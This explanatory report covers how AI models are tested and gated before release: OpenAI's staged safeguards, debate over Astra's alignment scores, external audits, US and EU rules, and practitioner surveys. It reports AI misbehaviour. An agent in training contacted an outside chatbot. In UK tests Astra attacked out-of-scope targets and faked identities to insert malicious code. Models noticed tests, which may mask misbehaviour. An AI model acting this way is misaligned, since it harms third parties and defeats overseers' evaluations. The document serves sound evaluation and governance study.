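OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company handles a model from training to release. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

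| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | The model's own alignment, filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without internet access.

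The second stage begins before any customer sees the model, but it already carries serious risk because the model can now reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before this stage, OpenAI runs alignment evaluations that can block a model from entering it. Some test for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and others replay past coding sessions. For Astra, OpenAI also restricted internal use at first, and paused any work that didn't meet the new safeguards.

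Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model again with automated tools, and reviews the alerts from internal use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. The company has stopped work at least once since the Hugging Face break-in, after an agent in training managed to contact an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

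The shop could release its agent in similar stages. The agent might first work with simulated refunds, then help staff who approve each refund, and only then issue refunds itself. Each stage would need its own gate because each gives the agent a new way to do harm.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These documents would be based on safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. Reviewers could then challenge each step of the argument instead of a single conclusion. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now, partly because AI models change in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

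### Can test scores show that a model is aligned?

OpenAI announced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Critics objected that scores on everyday tasks can't support such a general claim. Most of the tests cover practical tasks such as filling in forms or writing code, where little is at stake. They provide much less evidence of how the model would act if it could gain a lot by breaking a rule and had a good chance of getting away with it.

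The critics were also suspicious of the perfect scores. A model would score 0% on the honeypot test if it respected its limits, but also if it recognised the trap or had learned to avoid a few specific kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's table of alignment results also gives figures for Anthropic's models on only one of six tests, which is weak evidence for ranking Astra first in the world.

Astra's behaviour improved in several different kinds of test, which is the best evidence that it did not only learn to recognise traps. Replays of ordinary coding sessions contain fewer clues that they are tests, so Astra should have improved little there if that were all it had learned, but serious flags fell by about half. OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, also said that the improvements came mainly from general methods that the company was developing long before the Hugging Face incident, and that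 the honeypot test was unlike the tasks in Astra's training.

A drop of half is still much smaller than the drop from 48% to zero on the honeypot. This is what one would expect if Astra really did behave better and also recognised some of the more obvious tests. The evidence supports the claim that Astra behaved better than Sol in the situations OpenAI tested, but not the broader claim about all the world's models. The first claim covers most of what OpenAI needed to know before replacing Sol with Astra.

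OpenAI moved some way towards this view. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, along with the limits of each.

Barez warned in the Science Media Centre's collection that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. If OpenAI trains a successor to GPT-6.1 this way, it will need new tests to find out whether the successor is more honest or only better at the old tests.

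### Tests by outside bodies

Outside testers can try situations that the developer didn't think of, and they have less to gain from a good result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated world and checked whether the model attacked anything outside the assignment.

| Instructions to Astra | Runs with out-of-scope attacks |
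|---|---|
| Did not mention whether it could use the internet | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Explicitly ruled out internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

In some runs, Astra created false identities to win the trust of simulated software developers, then tried to get malicious code into their projects. OpenAI's honeypot test had found no such overreach, so a 0% score on one test poorly predicted the results of a test with a different design. The results also show how much a clear instruction helps, so the shop should tell its agent which systems it may not touch, and test it with and without that instruction.

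Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. The Institute cautioned that its 12% result would be weaker evidence about real use if Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies the environment as simulated. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, saw little misbehaviour, but it didn't treat the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour because 41% of Astra's samples mentioned the possibility of a test.

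Such testing also carries risks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests. A tester needs to isolate an unreleased model as strongly as the developer does, because the model can do damage from either one's systems.

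Outsiders usually have less time and access than the developer's own staff. Apollo Research, for example, had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see Sol's reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an attempt to reduce this gap. Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results.

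Even if these testers get better access, OpenAI's leadership still makes the launch decision. Unless a law or regulator prevented it, the company could release a model that every outside tester had advised against. Barez welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, wants governments to set enforceable limits.

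## What do regulators and governments require before launch?

Few rules in force in December 2026 set a limit that a model must meet before launch. Some require an absolute standard, such as an acceptable level of risk. Others let a developer compare the new model with an existing one, or require only that the developer publish what it did. The table covers the main rules in the United States and the European Union.

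| Rule | Models covered | What the developer must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US change control plans | AI in medical devices | The update passes tests that the regulator accepted in advance | In use |
| US bank guidance | Statistical models, mainly at large banks | No fixed standard; the bank validates the model | Current since April 2026, but not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For example, software that screens job applicants | The system meets thresholds set in advance, and the remaining risk is acceptable | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
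| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Models such as those behind ChatGPT | The provider has evaluated the model and reduced serious risks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The most advanced models | The developer has published its safety rules and follows them | In force |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Nothing; developers may offer the government early access | In force, but the details were still secret in October |

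The shop's router would probably fall outside all of these rules. But if the shop uses a language model to answer customers in the EU, those customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the EU has recently delayed other parts of the AI Act, but not this duty.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow when the device uses a model that the maker wants to retrain every few months. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the maker can then release updates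 the plan covers without a new application for each one.

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

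Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in head scans and alerts a radiologist. The version that the FDA authorised detects 92% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of the scans without one. The company's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on adult scans from more hospitals, to reduce false alarms |
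| Test | Run the authorised version and the update on 2,000 new scans, 500 of them with a bleed, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Acceptable result | The data rule out a loss of more than 2 points in bleeds detected, and show fewer false alarms |
| Effects | A missed bleed could delay treatment, so a radiologist still reads every scan |

The first update detects 462 of the 500 bleeds, and the authorised version detects 460. The update finds 9 bleeds that the authorised version misses, but misses 7 that the authorised version finds. By the shop's formula for paired comparisons, the gain is 0.4 points, with a lower bound of −0.9, so the update passes the first condition. On the other 1,500 scans, the update raises 105 false alarms, compared with 150 for the authorised version. It removes 75 of the old false alarms and adds 30 new ones, which gives a lower bound of +1.9 points.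 The company can release this update without asking the FDA again.

The company then trains a version that also reads children's scans. That version needs a new application, however good its results, because the plan covers only adults. If another update misses too many bleeds, the company has to keep the current version. It can't widen the 2-point margin on its own after seeing the results.

The main weakness is that the FDA reviews the plan, but the company runs the tests and decides whether each update passes. A company under pressure to release could run the test several times and keep the best result, unless the plan limits how often it may reuse the same scans.

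This plan compares every update with the version the FDA authorised, which prevents bio-creep, the build-up of small losses. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds a related protection by requiring makers to use the version of that earlier device that the FDA reviewed, not one updated under a change control plan.

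### Banks: validation and challenger models

From 2011, US banks followed guidance called SR 11-7, which advised that the people who validate a model should generally not be those who built or use it. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

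SR 26-2 keeps "effective challenge", a critical review by objective experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, reviewers would ask whether its inputs and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with actual defaults, and keep checking it as the economy changes.

The new guidance gives banks a lot of freedom:

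- Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.
- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It leaves out generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. Each bank has to decide how to control them.
- Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using the model earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on use.
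- The quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, and not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

The last point is reasonable, since a separate department can still do a careless review. But outsiders can check who a reviewer reports to more easily than how hard the reviewer looked for faults.

SR 26-2 includes comparison with other models as a validation method. Banks often do this with a challenger, a second model that scores the same cases as the one in use (the champion) but doesn't decide any of them. The challenger may be a candidate to replace the champion, or a simpler model that the bank keeps only as a check. This works like a shadow deployment, but the comparison can take years because the bank has to wait to see which borrowers repay.

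Lenders also lack repayment data on the applicants they reject. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications. Both models would approve the same 6,500, the champion approves another 500, and the challenger would have approved a different 500. Of the 500 borrowers that only the champion approved, 60 default (12%). The bank can't know how many of the challenger's 500 would have defaulted, because it turned them down. The shop has the same problem with products its website never shows.

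To find out, the bank could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom only the challenger would approve. If 7 of them default, the challenger's choices look safer, but the 5-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the bank would need more loans and more time to be confident. SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe how much evidence is enough to replace the champion.

### The EU's thresholds for high-risk systems

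The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring an offline gate. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test high-risk systems before placing them on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. Providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, which in practice means testing some slices separately.

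The EU AI Act lets the provider set the thresholds its model must meet in testing. A company that sells recruitment software might decide that its model must recognise at least 90% of qualified applicants, with 95% confidence. If the current model recognises 94% and a new one recognises 91%, the new model could pass with enough test data, because Article 9 doesn't require a comparison with the previous version. The provider must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, but a low threshold can make a weak model look acceptable. For most stand-alone systems, the provider checks its own compliance.

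A major change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Much like the FDA's plans, Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after launch. Changes to these systems don't count as major if the provider specified them in the first assessment.

Nobody has to meet these testing duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amendment (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. Without the standards,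 providers would have had to guess which metrics and thresholds were suitable.

The same amendment added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 and works more like an absolute standard. Providers may not launch AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A provider can hardly know whether its generator is covered without trying to provoke such output before launch. Under the regulation, safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, but it doesn't specify what failure rate would count as adequate.

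### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The rules cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

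The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which include attacking it, and record the results. The provider must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets no score that would stop a launch.

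A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and to release a model only if its risks are within that level. As in Article 9, the company sets the standard, but the code also requires it to send the Commission a report on each model.

### California's transparency law and the complaint against OpenAI

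California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessments they made under the framework. California State Assembly analysts describe a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

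SB 53 lets each developer choose its own rules instead of defining a safe model, and the state can penalise developers for breaking the rules they chose. This gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because precise promises are easier to break.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

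OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed all three releases under the older framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity, where the older assessment covers mostly the same risks. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI published relevant evidence, such as how often Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, but didn't use it to assign a tier. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, the dispute is about how much of its assessments the law required it to publish.

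Only California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53, so the complaint is an allegation, not a ruling. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Whether a company has complied with its own framework can depend on the wording. In an earlier complaint, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Because the clarification came out with the model, outsiders can't tell whether the test results influenced it, just as they can't with a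 margin chosen after the test.

### Government access before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary process with developers:

1. The government tests models' hacking abilities on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
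2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to selected partners, which may happen well before the public launch. The order sets a threshold for which models the process covers, but it does not require a model to achieve any particular result before release. It also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

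Critics argue that the government has created a licensing system anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, points to the events that followed the order. On 12 June, ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access. The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, published by Lawfare. On 26 June, OpenAI, which had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

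*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. But it also cites two unnamed people who said the administration was now choosing which organisations could use the newest models.

The order's wording doesn't settle the dispute, because the clause on licensing means only that the section creates no new power to require a licence. The government can still use powers it already had, such as export controls. A developer that refuses early access doesn't break any rule in the order, but after the action against Anthropic it has good reason to fear that the government could block its launch by other means. A government request can therefore become a condition of launch in practice, although two cases are too few to show that every developer will need permission.

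Conner wrote both the Lawfare article and the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so they count as one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and its author had already made that argument when Trump signed the order. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a law behind them, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that companies can challenge in court.

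The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret when Conner's article appeared on 13 October. A developer outside the process therefore can't check its model against the government's threshold before asking for a decision. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test questions classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or abilities, so developers know whether to expect a review.

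Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could lose pre-launch access to American models. The institute found out-of-scope attacks by Astra that OpenAI's honeypot test had missed.

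## What do surveys and interviews show about how teams test in practice?

Few laws prescribe how to test a model, so most teams decide for themselves. Most evidence on what they do comes from interviews and voluntary surveys, which are more useful for understanding why teams test as they do than for estimating how common each practice is.

### Machine learning engineers in 2021 and 2022

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who kept models running for uses such as advertising, banking and self-driving cars. They recruited them through professional networks and open calls on Discord, Slack and Twitter. Six worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at medium-sized companies and six at companies with 1,000 or more.

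Ten of the engineers described releasing models in stages and evaluating them at each stage. One team launched a chatbot to a very small share of traffic and slowly increased it. When product staff noticed an odd suggestion, the engineers added a rule to filter it out. The title of the study's 2024 version, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, quotes an engineer's reason for this caution.

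Ten engineers also kept changing their test sets. At one company, three people met every week to go through failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples for a new test set. Frequent changes caused trouble when colleagues made them separately. Seven engineers recalled bugs that arose because people on the same team evaluated models differently. Another team wrote common guidelines and put all changes through one queue. This slowed its releases, but its engineer said the team would much rather hold up a deployment than deploy a bad model.

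Eight engineers stressed metrics that matter to the business. One company fully released a model change only if significantly more people subscribed to the product.

These counts are not adoption rates. The interviews were open-ended, so an engineer who used staged releases may not have mentioned them. People who volunteer for interviews about running models in production also probably care about the subject more than most.

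### US hospitals

The closest thing to a population figure for classical models comes from a US government survey described in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The survey went to every US hospital, and 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the responses to account for the kinds of hospital that responded less often. The table covers hospitals that used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to get worse.

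| Check | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that check any of their models hardly changed, but hospitals that check now cover more of their models. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported that 61% of hospitals checked accuracy in 2023. That is close to the official figure for hospitals that checked all or most of their models, so comparing it with the 82% for 2024 would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

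In 2024, 15% of surveyed hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models' accuracy. The survey doesn't show how good the checks were or whether a poor result ever stopped a model from being used. Most hospitals used models from the supplier of their patient record system, so they were often checking a finished product.

### Teams that build with language models

Four academic studies cover language models and agents: *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) and *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The last is about software engineering agents, which write, test or repair code.

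| Study | Who answered | When | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Microsoft staff: 26 interviews and 182 survey answers on language models | Published October 2024 | Company channels, and emails to 12,878 people, of whom under 3% replied |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviews, at organisations with fewer than 5 to more than 500 people | February to May 2025 | Professional networks, social media and conferences |
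| Pan and colleagues | 20 interviews, and 86 survey answers about agents in use or on trial | April to November 2025 | Professional networks, industry events and an online course |
| Lyu and colleagues | 20 interviews, 15 of them at large technology companies, and 80 survey answers | Interviews from February to May 2026 | Networks, conferences and referrals, plus the survey site Prolific |

None of these is a random sample, so the shares below describe the people who answered and not the whole industry.

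| Practice | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a set of test tasks with expected answers | 5 of 20 teams | Pan and colleagues |
| Have tried running offline tests on a schedule | 29.6% | Nahar and colleagues |
| Have people check outputs | 74% | Pan and colleagues |
| Begin by trying the product informally | 12 of 19 people | van der Maden and colleagues |
| Use a model as a grader | 52% | Pan and colleagues |
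| Have tried a model as a grader | 50.6% | Nahar and colleagues |
| Have tried A/B tests | 36.7% | Nahar and colleagues |
| Compare the agent with other software or with people | 39% | Pan and colleagues |

Pan and colleagues write that these teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, so the 74% figure shows only how many use it. The figure also counts human approval of an agent's actions after launch, such as when engineers decide whether to carry out its suggestions. Only 31 people answered the question. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%.

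The 39% doesn't measure how many teams compare a candidate with the incumbent, because the question was about alternatives to using an agent at all. The 29.6% is the closest figure for automatic testing, but running tests every night is different from running them on every change. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that running an agent's tests on every code change would cost too much.

Every team Pan and colleagues interviewed that used a model grader also had people review some of the results. Typically, answers the grader scored with low confidence went to experts, who also checked a random sample of the rest. Only 3 of the 19 people in the study by van der Maden and colleagues used model graders. Those interviews took place in early 2025 and covered several very small organisations, so the low figure may not apply to larger teams today.

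At Microsoft, live stages were more common than scheduled offline tests. All the teams interviewed there used canary releases, while 36.3% of survey respondents said their teams lacked proper or consistent evaluation. (The paper by van der Maden and colleagues reverses this figure and says that only 36.3% had proper evaluation.)

A survey by LangChain found a similar pattern. According to KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview*, 89% of respondents monitored their agents but only 52.4% tested them offline. LangChain's own report, *State of Agent Engineering*, adds that 22.8% of those with agents in production did no evaluation at all. LangChain sells tools for building and testing agents, so it benefits from attention to this gap, and many of the respondents probably use its products.

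In the most recent interviews, by Lyu and colleagues, teams said they increasingly define their tests before they build an agent, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change has helped. One company has a data science team that runs evaluations after every deployment. But most of these interviewees work at large technology companies, which probably test more than other companies do.

### Why testing is often weak

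Good test data take a lot of work. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, one automating insurance approvals and one handling software incidents, spent months collecting and labelling examples. For coding agents, a team also has to rebuild the software environment each task needs. Some teams use synthetic data instead. At Microsoft, where privacy rules stop engineers from reading customers' conversations, 42.1% of respondents reported depending heavily on synthetic data because they had little access to real data.

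One company customises its voice agents for each client, with different tools and local dialogue, so a single test set can't cover them all. An engineer told Lyu and colleagues that public benchmarks stopped being useful within about three months because developers optimised for them. Another engineer ran the same model and software twice, got different scores, and concluded, "The regression test itself is broken." Repeated trials and standard errors can account for much of that variation, but they multiply the cost of testing.

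Many teams don't know what to measure. Nahar and colleagues heard that the hardest question was what counts as a bug, and 46.5% of their survey respondents said teams chose measures ad hoc. Some results also take too long to arrive. The team behind the insurance agent, for example, learns of a mistake only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

Even teams that have test results often can't use them, as was the case for 17 of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed. If a chatbot scores 4.6 out of 10, the fault may lie in the prompt, the model or the document search, and the score doesn't show which. This hinders improving a product more than deciding whether to launch it, because a team can hold back a product that scores badly without knowing why. But the team has to agree on a pass mark first, and one interviewee got no answer when she asked whether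 her company would withdraw its product over bad scores.

Deadlines make this worse. Another interviewee said that when he reported problems late in development, colleagues launched anyway and promised to deal with them later, but nobody ever invested in fixing them. His account suggests a simple remedy: agree on which tests must pass before launch while the date is still far off.

### Small teams and large companies

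Large companies can share testing resources across teams. Microsoft gives its product teams common evaluation tools and releases features to successive groups of users, starting with its own staff. A Deployment Safety Board must approve every feature based on a language model before release, and again after a major change such as a new model. In the earlier study by Shankar and colleagues, five of the six engineers at large companies mentioned staged releases, compared with five of the other twelve. Those numbers are too small to prove a difference, but in the hospital survey, medium and large hospitals, and those that belong to a larger system, were also more likely to check their models for accuracy and bias.

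Small teams have fewer people to write tests and fewer users to try a candidate model on. A startup with 200 customers has too few to detect a small rise in complaints with an A/B test, but the people who build its product can read a large share of the outputs.

Teams at large companies struggle to find good measures too. Van der Maden and colleagues heard similar complaints from a tiny startup and a large enterprise. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 15 of whom worked at large technology companies, and 18 of the 20 said they lacked a signal they could trust to show whether an agent's output was good.

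### Is trying the model by hand enough?

Practitioners call informal testing a "vibe check". They type in some requests, read the replies and judge whether the product seems good. Vibe checks are also common among people who use models. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of 51 volunteers recruited on social media had tested models this way, and 83% wanted tools to make it more structured or automatic.

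Some people think informal checks are enough for an early product. In *Evals are the new PRD*, the podcast host Aakash says he has interviewed product leaders whose AI features helped add $500 million to $1 billion to their companies' value "just on vibes". An early product may change so much in a week that written tests would soon be useless. A person can also notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's expert testers did in 2025 when GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off. van der Maden and colleagues go further and argue that informal checks are a necessary part of testing language models, not just a stopgap until better measures arrive.

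Aakash's guest Ankur Goyal, whose company sells evaluation tools, replied that vibe checks are a form of evaluation but don't scale. The success stories are also weak evidence, because founders whose products failed after the same kind of testing rarely appear on podcasts.

If the shop tests informally by having someone read 30 replies, a fault that affects 10% of replies has a 96% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰), but a fault that affects 1% has only a 26% chance. Comparing two versions is harder. If the current version gives bad replies 4% of the time and the candidate 8%, the expected result from reading 30 replies from each is about one bad reply from the current version and two from the candidate, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reading replies is therefore useful for finding common faults in a new product but unreliable for telling whether a mature one has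 got slightly worse.

Supporters of informal testing also point to coding agents. *Are evals dead?*, a blog post by LangWatch, which sells testing tools, reports the claim that Claude Code has no written evaluations and replies that not everyone is building a coding agent. The claim is also wrong about Claude Code in 2026, when Anthropic tested one change for several weeks. Claude Code's faults that spring don't show which approach is better, because written tests missed one and staff who used the product missed another.

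Experienced practitioners still disagree about the value of evaluations. Steve (2026), in *Eval Theatre*, notes that two people who have shipped more than 50 AI products for businesses are less enthusiastic about formal evaluations than some well-known teachers of the subject. Khan (2026), in *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway*, takes a middle position, arguing that agents with similar benchmark scores can be very different, so teams should use realistic tasks and check that improvements last in real use.

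The two methods work well together. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues first tries a model by hand to learn what to look for. He then generates many more replies with different models and settings, and asks users to rate them. The shop could start more simply by saving the 30 messages and the verdicts on them, so staff can repeat the check on the next version. Informal testing alone is no longer enough once customers rely on what the product already does or a rare mistake could be expensive.

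A team could settle the question for its own product by retesting old releases, including some that went well and some that it had to withdraw. Staff who don't remember the releases would judge each one by hand, with the labels removed. The team would then run the written tests on the same releases and compare how many bad ones each method caught and how many good ones each rejected. The comparison is fair only if the written tests exclude cases added because of those failures.

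### Do formal gates lead to fewer bad releases?

None of these studies links formal gates to fewer bad releases. Nahar and colleagues say they did not rigorously evaluate how well their catalogued practices work. The practitioners who recommended those practices had chosen to try them and were reporting their own impressions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) comes closer, because it studied how well part of one company's agent benchmark could predict the full score. But it did not measure whether the shorter test would catch regressions or lead to the right release decisions.

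Two vendor surveys link testing to teams' confidence and to the number of problems they report. Inngest's *2026 durable execution benchmark report* (2026) found that teams were three times as likely to report confidence in their systems if they ran evaluations, diagnosed failures quickly and used tools with built-in monitoring. Confident teams may not have fewer failures, and the result does not separate running evaluations from the other two habits. Galileo's *The State of Eval Engineering Report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 500 practitioners, says that the best teams measure more thoroughly and also report more problems. Thorough testing may reveal problems that other teams miss, so a count of reported problems could make careful teams look worse.

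Comparing companies that have gates with companies that don't would also be misleading, since those with gates tend to be larger and have more staff to prevent faults in other ways. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some launches to a formal gate and others to its usual review, then counting how many it had to roll back within a month. If 10% of launches under the usual review were rolled back and the gate halved that rate, the company would need about 430 launches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that retrains thousands of models, as Uber does, could reach that number quickly. The experiment should also count the good candidates that each method delayed or rejected, because a gate that blocked every launch would have no rollbacks.
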